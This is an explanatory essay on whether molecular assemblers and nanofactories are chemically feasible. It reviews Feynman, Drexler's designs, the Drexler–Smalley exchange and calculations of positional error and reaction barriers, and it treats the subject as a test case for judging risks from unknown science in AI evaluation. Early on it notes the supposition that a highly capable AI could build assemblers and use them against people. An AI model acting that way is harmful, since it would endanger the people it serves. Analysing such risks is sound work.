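# Is Molecular Nanotechnology Feasible? The Drexler–Smalley Debate and What It Teaches About Risks from Unknown Science

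## What molecular assemblers are and why their feasibility matters

A molecular assembler is a proposed device that builds structures by holding reactive molecules and moving them one by one to chosen places on a growing object. Nobody has built one. The engineer Eric Drexler sketched the idea in 1981 and named the device in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon, replied that such machines could never work, because their mechanical fingers would not fit in the space around a reaction and atoms would stick to them.

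Drexler thought assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers, and so either remake the world or destroy it. He expected this within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest. Some writers on AI risk, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky, suppose that a highly capable AI could build assemblers much sooner and use them against people. How seriously to take these claims depends first on whether assemblers are chemically possible.

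### Bonds, barriers and heat

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or about six and a half carbon–carbon bonds laid end to end. An atom is about one ten-thousandth the size of a bacterium, which is about one ten-thousandth the size of a mosquito.

Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons, hold together most of the molecules that matter here. These bonds have preferred lengths and angles, which give molecules their shapes. They are also strong compared with thermal energy. Breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy suited to single atoms). The typical thermal energy at room temperature, which physicists write k_BT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature), is about 0.026 eV, roughly 140 times less. Heat still keeps every atom moving. Molecules in a liquid tumble and collide, and atoms in a solid vibrate about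 fixed positions.

Many reactions that would release energy overall do not happen by themselves, because the old bonds have to stretch before the new ones can form. The height of that energy hump is the activation barrier, Eₐ. Now and then the random jostling of heat carries the atoms over it, and a common rough estimate of how often is

rate ≈ ν × exp(−Eₐ / k_BT),

where ν, about 10¹³ per second, is the frequency at which the atoms vibrate. The exponential makes the rate extremely sensitive to the barrier. At room temperature a barrier of 0.5 eV gives some 40,000 crossings a second. A barrier of 1 eV gives one every couple of hours, and a barrier of 2 eV gives one in about a thousand times the age of the universe. Any building machine has to get the intended reaction over its barrier while leaving the barriers to all the unintended ones high.

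Chemists ordinarily make molecules by mixing reactants in solution and choosing conditions in which the desired reaction is fastest. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed machinery that would instead position the reactive groups with atomic precision. Drexler pointed out that in solution, thermal agitation has to bring the molecules together in the right orientation and with enough energy. A machine could hold them in the best relative position and apply force to supply part of the activation energy. Forming or breaking chosen bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts is called mechanosynthesis.

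*Engines of Creation* illustrates the difference with a rounded molecule that has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. If a chemist wants to replace exactly one of them, a small reagent molecule drifting in the liquid will seldom react with only that atom. Chemists have ways round this problem. Gene synthesis machines, for instance, add one unit of DNA to the end of a chain, wash away the leftovers and then add the next, so that only one site is open at a time. But this method works best for chains, whereas a positioning machine would select the hydrogen by its location alone.

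A single assembler would also be slow, because it would make one bond at a time, while a flask holds an enormous number of molecules reacting in parallel. Even at a million operations a second, about the speed of a fast enzyme, one machine would take more than a billion years to place the 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon. Useful output therefore needs vast numbers of machines, and the obvious way to get them is to have machines make machines. Replication entered the subject for this reason, well before anyone worried about it.

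### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk to the American Physical Society. Caltech's magazine printed it two months later as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Most of the talk was about tiny writing, better microscopes and small computers. Near the end he asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they liked, "within reason", since a chemically unstable arrangement would not last. He saw nothing in the principles of physics that ruled this out, but said the practical obstacle was that we are too big.

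Feynman suggested using machines to build smaller machines. An operator's hands would drive ten sets of mechanical hands at a quarter of the scale, which would make a hundred sets at a sixteenth, and so on down to a billion lathes, each 1/4,000 the size of an ordinary one. Together they would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He warned that precision would have to improve at every stage and that very small parts stick to each other, so a nut unscrewed from its bolt would not drop off. He also guessed that by the time physicists could assemble molecules to order, chemists would have learned to make anything, and the method would be useless. Few scientists cited the talk in the following twenty years.

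Drexler came across it in 1979. He kept the goal but started from molecules instead of lathes. Cells already contain molecular struts, motors and pumps, as well as ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. His 1981 paper proposed learning to design new proteins, making protein machines that position reactive molecules, and using those machines to build a second generation from tougher materials.

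The usual objection at the time was that nobody could predict how a protein would fold. Drexler answered that designing a protein to fold predictably is an engineering problem, and an easier one than the scientific problem of predicting how natural proteins fold. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and an engineer can ignore all the ones whose folding is hard to predict. His argument has held up well. By 2006, he reported that designing and making a new protein took weeks.

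Drexler then argued that a sceptic would have to believe at least one of three things: that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins cannot make up complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines. Protein design has since been achieved, and living cells are good evidence against the second claim. The case for assemblers therefore depends on refuting the third, where the 1981 paper offered the least support. It cited the general success of organic chemistry and claimed that machines could direct the same reactions to specific sites. Drexler acknowledged that he was reasoning by analogy, and observed that people accept that a clock could be made of zirconium without asking for a formal proof. But a machine that builds diamond in a vacuum may differ from a ribosome more than a zirconium clock differs from a brass one.

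*Engines of Creation* presented the case to a general audience and answered some objections from physics. Atoms hold their positions well enough despite quantum uncertainty, because their nuclei are heavy. Heat causes more trouble, but the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes less than one error in 10¹¹ operations, with the help of proofreading enzymes. Drexler concluded that "assemblers definitely are feasible", because molecular machines already perform the basic functions and such parts can combine into complex systems. That conclusion seems too strong, since cells prove that some kind of programmable molecular machinery can work at room temperature, but not that a very different kind can.

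The technical case came later, in a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book *Nanosystems* (1992), which replaced the earlier work's analogies with calculations of vibration, error rates and energy loss. Thirteen of the book's sixteen chapters cover physical principles and the design of components and systems, and two cover how such systems might be developed.

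### Four things that people call nanotechnology

In the letter that opens the 2006 edition of *Engines*, Drexler recalled how "nanotechnology", the word he had popularised, came to cover other work. Researchers already working on small particles, thin coatings, fibres and transistors found that their work attracted much more interest when they called it nanotechnology. These nanomaterials are already on sale, but their makers mostly handle atoms in bulk, as steelmakers do, without controlling where each one goes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into Drexler's proposals, instead used the term "atomically precise manufacturing" for making products in which the position of every atom, or nearly every atom, is specified.

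A molecular assembler is a single machine that would build things by controlling when and where molecules react. The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* likens it to an industrial robot that holds reactive groups. An assembler does not have to copy itself, but the public came to associate assemblers with self-replication because *Engines of Creation* described ones that do.

By 1992 Drexler had dropped tiny self-copying machines as needlessly complex and inefficient. He preferred what proponents now call a nanofactory, a stationary installation, perhaps small enough for a desktop, in which many mechanisms fixed in place do the mechanosynthesis. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists its inputs as simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, plus electrical power and cooling. Drexler claimed that technical studies suggested a 10-kilogram factory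 could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. He repeated his argument against replicators in a 2004 newspaper article, *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

Exponential growth does not require tiny replicators. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler also argued that nanofactories could quickly make more nanofactories, and his list of capabilities included doubling the stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). But nanofactories lack the independence of tiny replicators, because a nanofactory stays where someone put it and stops when the feedstock runs out.

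The free-living replicator has that independence. It is a nanomachine that makes working copies of itself from whatever materials surround it, as a bacterium does, and people fear it under the name "grey goo". Besides the abilities of an assembler, it would need ways to find and purify raw materials, a source of energy, a full set of instructions on board, and the ability to survive water, oxygen and dirt. The replicators in *Engines* were less independent, because Drexler expected any sensible design to depend on specially prepared materials. But he held in 2004 that physical law allows runaway replicators. A working nanofactory would therefore be strong evidence that mechanosynthesis is feasible but rather weak evidence that free-living replicators are, and the more alarming AI scenarios generally need free-living replicators.

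### Why diamondoid, and which diamondoid

The material in Drexler's later designs is "diamondoid", a word with two meanings. In chemistry it means a family of small hydrocarbon cages whose carbon atoms are arranged as in diamond. The simplest is adamantane, with ten carbon atoms and sixteen hydrogens. *Researchers Use World's Smallest Diamonds to Make Wires Three Atoms Wide* (2016), from the US national laboratory SLAC, describes how scientists at SLAC and Stanford used diamondoids to assemble the thinnest possible electrical wires.

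Drexler uses "diamondoid" much more broadly, for any stiff solid with a dense, three-dimensional network of covalent bonds. The reference entry *Diamondoid* gives diamond and sapphire as examples, along with similar solids containing nitrogen, oxygen, silicon or sulphur. The forum essay *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* notes that most journal papers use the chemists' meaning, so a laboratory success with adamantane is not evidence that anyone can make a diamondoid gear.

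Stiffness matters because of heat. If a part behaves like a spring of stiffness k_s, thermal vibration displaces its tip by a typical distance

x = √(k_BT / k_s).

At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of a bond length. With a stiffness of 0.1, it wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than a carbon–carbon bond, so it will often deliver its molecule to the wrong atom. Proteins are floppy because many of their bonds bend or rotate, whereas each carbon atom in diamond is bonded to four neighbours and can barely move. Drexler's abstract *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines* gave predictability and stability as further reasons for choosing diamond-like materials. Proteins also need water and moderate temperatures, while a rigid covalent machine could in principle work in a vacuum, with reactive molecules that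 water would destroy.

A stiffer proposed machine should hold its position better, but there is less evidence from biology that it could work. Every working example of programmable molecular machinery is soft and wet, and Drexler himself remarked that no cell makes diamond fibre.

### What the dispute can test

Human evaluators can test whether an AI system helps with harms they already understand, such as a known pathogen or a familiar kind of cyberattack. Unknown-science risk is the risk that a more capable system uses physical effects or engineering possibilities that its evaluators do not know about and so cannot test for.

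Molecular assemblers are about as close as history offers to a worked example of judging risks from unknown science. Evaluators had to assess a capability that nobody had built and that known physics may permit, while eminent people flatly disagreed about it, and more than forty years of evidence has accumulated since. Even a careful outsider like Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not fully understand the significance, "or even the meaning", of many of the proposed applications. The example is imperfect because the idea is public and needs no new physics. Feynman made a similar distinction in 1959 when he said he was not inventing anti-gravity, which would be possible only if the laws are not what we think. Assemblers can therefore teach something about overlooked engineering, but much less about undiscovered effects.

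"Is it feasible?" also combines questions that need different evidence. One is whether physics permits the machine at all. Calculation can provide much of the evidence for this, and a single sound design would show that the machine is possible, while ruling it out would take a general principle that excludes every design.

Whether we can get from present tools to that machine is a separate question. A structure can be stable once made and still be out of reach, because each tool along the way must be buildable with the previous ones. *Nanosystems* addresses this problem by working backwards from diamondoid factories to simpler machines that operate in solution, and then to things chemists might make.

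The amount of experiment the route would need matters most for claims about AI. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* draws a comparison with computers. Engineers knew the electrical relay in the 1820s, and the idea of a machine that runs a stored program came soon after, but relay computers were built much later because engineers lacked a good theory of computation. If assemblers are also delayed by a lack of theory, a sufficiently good reasoner could save decades. But if researchers lack many measurements, such as which reactions go wrong on which surfaces and how often, someone has to run the experiments, however clever the planner is.

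## The arguments Drexler and Smalley exchanged

Smalley published his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in the September 2001 Scientific American. Later that year, Drexler and seven colleagues posted a rebuttal through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow (Foresight Institute, *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*). Drexler sent Smalley open letters in April and July 2003. Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, then published a four-part exchange, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*. It consisted of Drexler's April letter, Smalley's reply, Drexler's answer and a last letter from Smalley.

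Drexler and Smalley were fairly rude to each other and often had different machines in mind. But their texts contain real arguments, and Smalley's final claim is much better than his first ones.

### Fat fingers

Finney (2001) copied the core of Smalley's article into a mailing-list message, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Smalley began with the fact that the electrons holding atoms together do not each belong to a single bond. How an atom bonds depends on the identity and exact position of all its neighbours. A machine that inserts an atom therefore has to control the neighbours too, which in an ordinary reaction means five to fifteen atoms. Smalley assumed that each would need its own manipulator arm. The arms are also made of atoms, and the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, so they would not all fit. He called this problem fundamental and concluded that self-replicating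 mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world".

Smalley is right that neighbouring atoms affect a bond and that fifteen arms would not fit, but he wrongly assumes that every atom needs its own arm. If a tool moves a carbon atom with three hydrogens attached, the hydrogens move with it because they are bonded to the carbon. Drexler gave this answer in Chemical & Engineering News, where he pointed out that atoms are "sticky" and so stay attached to their neighbours without fingers.

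The 2001 rebuttal had made the point less clearly. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote it, repeated its reasoning in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They noted that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings up the other. The researchers Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), an instrument that images atoms by measuring a tiny current between a probe and a surface, and that can also move them. But Freitas and Merkle were counting reactants, whereas Smalley had counted atoms, and two molecules can easily have fifteen atoms between them. The number of atoms is not really the issue, though, because a machine can control a molecule without gripping each of its atoms separately.

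Drexler's side had a simpler argument. Ribosomes build proteins without a finger for each atom, so the fat fingers objection cannot hold as a general principle. However, a ribosome does surround the reacting groups with many carefully arranged atoms, a fact Smalley later used.

Freitas and Merkle also suggested avoiding the crowding altogether by having chemists make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, so that a machine would only have to join them. Bigger parts are easier to hold, but the bonds between two parts still form in a region as cramped as before, and if the parts are stiff, several bonds may have to form at the same time.

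Crowding still constrains individual designs. The tip of a tool has to fit among the atoms around the build site (the small area of surface where the machine adds or removes atoms), and some reactions need more than one tool. According to Freitas and Merkle, Merkle had discussed reactions that bring together two, three or four reactants on the tips of molecular tools. Designers have to check the geometry of each reaction to see whether its tools fit.

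### Sticky fingers

Smalley's other objection in 2001 was that the manipulator's atoms would bond to the atom they were carrying, so it would "often be impossible" to release that atom in the right spot. He called this problem, too, fundamental and unavoidable. That does not follow, because release that is often impossible may still work sometimes, and a builder can choose the reactions in which it does. Freitas and Merkle similarly argued that some unworkable reactions do not rule out a great number of workable ones.

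Whether a tool releases an atom onto a surface depends on how strongly each holds it. If the atom is bonded to both and the tool pulls away, the weaker connection will generally break, so the surface must hold the atom more tightly than the tool does. To collect its next atom, the tool must hold it more tightly than the source does. The bonding therefore has to get stronger from source to tool to surface, which requires either source molecules that start with a lot of chemical energy or some mechanical work by the machine along the way.

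An illustration that Drexler supplied to Chemical & Engineering News shows one way of doing that work. The tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained bond on the other molecule. A double bond consists of a sigma bond, which lies along the line between the atoms, and a pi bond, which forms where electron clouds overlap side by side. Once the carbon has attached to the other molecule, the tool turns 90 degrees. The turn disrupts the sideways overlap and breaks the pi bond, after which a pull can break the sigma bond and leave the carbon behind.

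This reaction is a good answer to the claim that fingers must always stick. It is the only specific mechanosynthetic reaction in the Chemical & Engineering News exchange, and it appears in a picture caption. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* traced a version that puts the carbon on a diamond surface to quantum-chemical calculations that Walch and Merkle published in 1998. Calculations can show that a reaction ought to work, but neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to a laboratory that had performed this one.

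### What "one atom at a time" meant

In his open letter of April 2003, Drexler accused Smalley of publicly misrepresenting him. He wrote that he had never proposed what he called "Smalley fingers", and that he had always proposed building by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, "not by manipulating individual atoms". The technical record supports him, since his 1981 paper already described positioning reactive groups. Smalley's imaginary robot also placed up to a billion atoms a second, about a thousand times the rate in *Nanosystems*.

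Smalley's misreading was easy to make, though, because Drexler's wording could suggest seizing atoms one by one. *Engines of Creation* had described placing atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement, and Drexler kept using similar language. In his July letter, *Toward closure*, Drexler (2003) said that he followed Feynman in arguing for "atom-by-atom control". He explained that this means controlling where each atom ends up in the product, as chemical and biological synthesis do, not seizing each atom on the way there.

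In his July letter, Drexler tried to show that Smalley had contradicted himself. Smalley had told a Senate committee in 1999 that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time", had said in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would take magic fingers, and in March 2003 had again praised building one atom at a time. Drexler suggested that Smalley had abandoned his 2001 position. Smalley, too, may have used the phrase loosely, to describe the product rather than the method, but neither man seems to have read the other that charitably.

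In his December reply, Smalley apologised for any offence and said that reading *Engines* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology. He treated Drexler's letter as an admission that assemblers with fingers would never work. He then tried to extend his argument to molecules, saying that a reactive molecule should need even more fingers than an atom because it has several atoms to control. This repeats the original error, since bonds already hold most of those atoms. The argument does raise a reasonable worry, because a reactive molecule can rearrange itself or react with the wrong neighbour. Adding fingers seems unlikely to prevent this, but Smalley soon stated the worry better.

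### Enzymes and water

Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither have nor need "Smalley fingers". Smalley took this to mean that an assembler would use something like an enzyme as its tool. He wrote, "Fine, then I agree that at least now it can do precise chemistry."

Baum printed this as a sentence in the middle of a letter, but it was a large concession. Smalley had argued in 2001 that nothing could control chemistry at this scale well enough to build with. He now accepted that one sort of nanoscale tool could, and the dispute moved to what such tools can make. (He had also misread Drexler again, who had only said that enzymes manage without fingers, and had not said that assemblers would contain any.)

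Smalley then argued that precise chemistry needs enzyme-like tools, and that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. This was why, he said, living things make wood, flesh and bone but not silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. An assembler that depends on water could therefore never make a laser or a computer memory, while one that works without water would need a kind of chemistry that, in Smalley's words, "has eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

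Smalley's premise about enzymes is false as he stated it. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded and which was not a neutral party, cited a 1984 paper in *Science* by Zaks and Klibanov showing that many enzymes also function in organic solvents without water. Some, such as lipase and alcohol dehydrogenase, can act on vapours with no liquid present. Smalley's list of materials is also odd. Copper is stable enough in water to be used for water pipes, so instability in water cannot be why cells make no copper wire.

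Dry chemistry in general is not mysterious either. Drexler mentioned chemical vapour deposition, which already produces diamond and semiconductors by reacting gases at a surface to leave a solid film. In a letter to the magazine, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. A source other than Drexler would be better, but the claim about water does look indefensible.

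Smalley's challenge still holds in a narrower form. An enzyme that works in a solvent other than water is evidence that precise catalysis does not require water, but it does not show that any enzyme-like tool can build silicon or diamond. Vapour deposition makes diamond, but it relies on heat and on vast numbers of molecules striking the surface at random, rather than placing chosen atoms at chosen sites. Nobody had made these materials with an enzyme's selectivity.

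Smalley also asked what would replace water in its other roles. Water pushes the oily parts of a protein together, which helps the chain fold into shape, and it surrounds and stabilises electric charges during a reaction. Drexler replied that a rigid machine could hold suitable chemical groups beside the reacting ones, where they would reproduce the effects of solvents and catalysts. That seems plausible in principle, since a stiff tool does not need water to fold it, but Drexler did not describe such a tool in his letter.

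### Steering a reaction

Smalley's last letter contained his best objection. He wrote that you cannot make molecules react as you wish by pushing them together, any more than you can make two people fall in love that way. The atoms have to follow a particular "reaction coordinate", the lowest-energy route from the starting arrangement to the finished one through a space with many dimensions.

Each of N atoms can move in three directions. Six combinations of these motions only shift or turn the whole group, which leaves 3N − 6 dimensions in which the group can change shape, or 39 for fifteen atoms. A rigid arm can set at most six numbers, three for its position and three for its angle. Smalley expected that an arm pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that getting the right one requires a fairly large group of other atoms that holds the reactants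 and guides them, "something very much like an enzyme".

But a chemist with a flask doesn't set any of these 39 numbers for any particular molecule, and reactions in flasks still follow their reaction coordinates because the forces between the atoms guide them. So the arm's lack of control over most of the dimensions does not by itself prevent the intended reaction. Success depends on whether that reaction has a much lower energy barrier than every competing one when the arm is in position.

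Flasks are forgiving in a way that assemblers are not, however. A chemist can purify the product and throw the mistakes away, whereas a machine that puts an atom in the wrong place may have to build on top of it. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Most chemists would be pleased with a step that works 99 percent of the time, but a thousand such steps would all succeed only about once in 23,000 attempts. If a part takes a million steps, an error rate of one in a million per step leaves only a 37 percent chance of making it without errors.

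Drexler had written that, "for suitably chosen reactants", positional control would allow steps at megahertz frequencies, or about a million a second, with the reliability of digital switches in a computer. He reasoned that a machine can prevent most side reactions by keeping reactants apart until it is time for them to meet, and can then hold them in the best alignment while they vibrate against each other.

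The rough formula for reaction rates gives the barriers this would require. In a microsecond the atoms vibrate about ten million times. For the intended reaction to fail less than once in a billion tries at room temperature, its barrier must be below about 0.34 eV, after allowing for any reduction from the machine's push. For an unwanted reaction to happen less than once in a billion tries, its barrier must be above about 0.95 eV. No physical law forbids a gap of that size, and holding the tool in one place puts most of the wrong targets out of reach. But it doesn't prevent reactions with the atoms immediately beside the right target, or stop the tool from rearranging itself. Simple mechanical motion can therefore produce precise chemistry, which Smalley denied, but he was right that it will do so only for reactions with unusually favourable barriers.

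### What Drexler's replies left out

Drexler's claim depends mostly on the words "for suitably chosen reactants." Smalley doubted that many suitable reactants exist, and Drexler did not list any. He wrote instead that if a reaction gives the wrong product, one should change the conditions or choose another target. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but as an argument it is too flexible, because no failed reaction could count against it.

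Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the details, saying its analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones found no obvious errors in the book and no clear violation of physical law, but complained that many vital components remained "black boxes". Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who studied the proposals closely, commented there that he and Jones were in a rather small minority of physicists who had read the book. With so few specialist readers, it could go a long time without being refuted. Moriarty added that nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step as *Nanosystems* outlined it, about fifteen years after Don Eigler's group at IBM first arranged individual atoms.

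Drexler's other main reply was that Smalley's questions went beyond chemistry to systems engineering. Smalley had asked how a nanobot would notice a damaged tool or correct an error, and Drexler answered with computers, conveyors and redundant parts that let a factory keep working when some components fail. This is a fair response to those questions, but redundancy helps only if most parts are made correctly, which again depends on the chemistry. Drexler also sketched a route from self-assembled molecular machines in solution to limited positional control, and then to machines with more control. He did not say which reactions would lead from one stage to the next.

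Smalley overreached in turn when he wrote that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. In 1950 nobody could have provided a fully specified strategy for landing on the Moon. The lack of such a strategy is some evidence that a technology is far off, but rather little evidence that it is impossible.

Drexler's allies sometimes treated the weakness of Smalley's arguments as evidence of rapid progress. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated large-scale replicator, a set of blocks from 1957, and the first fully automatic one in 2002. Freitas and Merkle added the same 45 years to experiments of 1970 and 1974, in which biologists assembled a living amoeba from parts of others. They suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, but neither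 did. They thought the schedule depended far more on money than on technical difficulty.

Smalley attacked the self-replicating nanobot of *Engines*, but Drexler was by then defending a nanofactory, with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Even if Smalley was right about the nanobot, the nanofactory could still be feasible. Smalley nevertheless ended his last letter by promising that there would be no such monster as the nanobot of Drexler's dreams, and accused Drexler of having scared children. KurzweilAI's *Nanobots, Real or Imagined* (2003) reports that when a New York Times article described the debate as being about "whether it is possible to build a nanobot", Drexler wrote to the editor that this ignored the central issue, the feasibility of molecular manufacturing.

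### The readers' letters

On 26 January 2004, Chemical & Engineering News printed eight letters about the debate under the title *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004). By Merkle's count, which the Foresight Institute published, five supported molecular manufacturing, one clearly opposed it and two seemed sceptical. Merkle was a party to the dispute, and so was at least one of the letter writers, Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute reported that Phoenix had concluded in December that Smalley had failed to show why Drexler's scheme could not work. Eight people who chose to write in are also a poor sample of chemists.

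The letters' arguments are more informative than the count. One writer knew of no fundamental law of physics that ruled out Drexler's concepts. Another called biology an "existence proof" that some form of molecular manufacturing is possible, which is true, but it doesn't show that Drexler's form is possible. One thought Smalley was ignorant of what biological catalysts can do, and another thought he was right about mechanical chemistry.

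One sceptic wondered whether molecular manufacturing would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total disorder of an isolated system does not decrease. Drexler answered in June 2004 that the same argument would rule out crystals and living things. He was right, because a machine can create order in its product if it releases enough heat to its surroundings. In the same letter, he invited opponents to identify specific faults in the published designs and offered to reply.

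Judging by the extracts Merkle chose, the readers mostly went back to whether general principles rule out assemblers, a question on which Drexler already had the stronger argument. They focused less on the chemistry Smalley had asked about at the end.

### "A very, very short list"

Smalley's final position was that he had never seen a convincing argument that the conditions and targets that "actually work reliably with mechanosynthesis" could be anything but "a very, very short list". This is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2001. Because it allows that a few reactions might work, he no longer needed a universal law against positioning molecules, only evidence that most reactions would go wrong.

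Experimenters can also test this claim. The 2001 claim was harder to test because it covered every self-replicating nanobot that anyone might design. A working nanobot would refute it, but short of that very little could count either way, because believers could hope for a better design and sceptics could say that a partial success was not a nanobot. The supporting claims about fingers and water were easier to test, and the evidence went against them. With the list, a laboratory can take one tool, one surface and one intended reaction, try it many times and count the failures. Each success makes the list longer, and repeated failures with well-chosen reactions would support Smalley. The silicon experiments of 2025 and 2026 bear directly on this claim.

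The claim is still vague. Smalley died in October 2005 without saying how reliable a reaction must be to get on the list, or how many reactions would make the list long. Length may also be the wrong measure. A ribosome makes an enormous variety of proteins by repeating essentially one reaction, and a single mechanosynthetic reaction might likewise build many different structures if it worked at many different sites. But fifty reactions that work only on one flat surface near absolute zero might not build anything useful.

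A better test is whether the reactions on the list are enough to build a particular object. To make a gear, a machine needs reactions that can start each new layer, fill it in, and finish the edges and corners, all without disturbing the atoms already in place. To copy itself, it also needs reactions that produce and recharge its own tools. Drexler's case requires at least one complete set of this kind, and he did not exhibit one. Smalley did not come close to showing that no such set exists, as his case requires.

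Argument alone could settle the objections from general principle, because a single counterexample, such as the ribosome, defeats a universal claim. It could also show where Drexler and Smalley had each assumed what he needed to prove. But someone had to calculate or measure the energy barrier for a particular side reaction on a particular surface, and neither Smalley's Nobel Prize nor Drexler's book of engineering analysis could substitute for that work.

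## What design calculations show

Drexler published his main calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). He wanted to show that certain machines would work if someone built them, not to predict what anyone would build or when. He calls this kind of analysis exploratory engineering.

### Exploratory engineering

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's description of the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". Drexler usually cites rocketry as a precedent. In a passage in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he explains that people in the early 20th century understood the physics of rocket propulsion well, but lacked the metalworking and engineering expertise to build large aerospace vehicles. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, could therefore work out in 1903 that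 a rocket could reach orbit, although nobody put anything there until 1957.

A calculation like Tsiolkovsky's gives a lower bound on what engineers could build, because if one crude design would work, engineers with better tools could do at least that well. A designer can also tolerate larger errors than a scientist can. An estimate of a bearing's friction that is wrong by a factor of ten is a bad prediction in physics, but the bearing may still work if it could tolerate a hundred times the estimated friction. Exploratory engineers therefore make assumptions unfavourable to the machine and leave large safety margins. Drexler said in a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative standard of proof, since it considered everything that a long series of machines, each building the next, might eventually make.

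Some quantities need much wider margins than others. A rough formula for reaction rates implies that an error of 0.1 eV in an energy barrier changes the calculated rate about 50-fold at room temperature, and one of 0.3 eV about 100,000-fold. So a tenfold margin that might be generous for a force could be nearly useless for a reaction rate. Margins also protect only against errors in quantities the designer thought to calculate, not against processes the designer overlooked.

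### How often an arm would miss

The method is at its best with positional error, because the calculation is short and uses well-tested physics. The earlier formula for thermal wobble, x = √(k_BT / k_s), treats the arm as a spring. Heat gives a spring an average stored energy of ½k_BT, and a spring displaced by x stores ½k_s x². Setting the two equal gives the formula. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m) at 300 K, the result is the 0.020 nanometres (nm) already quoted. This treatment ignores quantum effects, but according to Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, it agrees with the quantum result to within about 10 percent at body temperature, for displacements above roughly 0.01 nm.

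The tip's position follows a bell curve of that width. Suppose that the tool can be off by up to 0.1 nm. Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.15 to 0.25 nm apart, so this is roughly where the tool starts to be nearer to the wrong one. A miss of 0.1 nm is 4.9 times the typical displacement, and along any one axis it happens about once in a million placements. At 20 N/m, the typical displacement shrinks only to 0.014 nm, but a miss of 0.1 nm is now 6.9 times as large as that, and it happens about four times in a trillion. Doubling the stiffness has made errors more than 200,000 times rarer. (An arm can stray sideways along two axes, which raises the rates to about six in a million and three in a hundred billion.)

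This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials. The stiffness of a rod fixed at one end is proportional to the elastic modulus of its material, which measures resistance to stretching, and to the fourth power of its thickness. It is inversely proportional to the cube of its length. A diamond rod 100 nm long and 20 nm thick has a stiffness of about 25 N/m. A protein rod of the same shape would have perhaps 0.07 N/m, and thermal motion would move its tip by a quarter of a nanometre. To match the diamond rod's stiffness, a protein rod of the same length would have to be nearly as thick as it is long.

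The tool at the end of the arm can make misses much more likely, because two springs joined end to end are softer than either alone. Drexler proposed one tool, a long, thin molecule that pulls a hydrogen atom off a surface, and estimated its sideways stiffness at the tip as about 6 N/m. On a 20 N/m arm, the combined stiffness is only 4.6 N/m, and misses along one axis rise from four in a trillion to about one in 1,200. Drexler suggested bracing the tool's flexible base. Cooling also helps, since the error depends only on the ratio of temperature to stiffness. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the same unbraced combination misses about four times in a hundred billion.

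So heat does not prevent a machine from holding a tool over a chosen atom. If the error rate is too high, a designer can make the arm thicker, brace the tool or cool the machine. But the bell curve only describes the tool's position. A tool in the right place can still fail to react, or cause the wrong reaction, as Smalley warned. The target may also have moved, because the surface vibrates too and sometimes undergoes chemical changes of its own.

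### From position to reaction

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports that *Nanosystems* gives an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per placement for a manipulator arm of about 4 million atoms. By the rough formula in the previous section, a machine doing a million operations a second could reach that rate only if every unwanted reaction had a barrier above about 1.3 eV. For one error in a billion, the barriers would have to be above about 0.95 eV.

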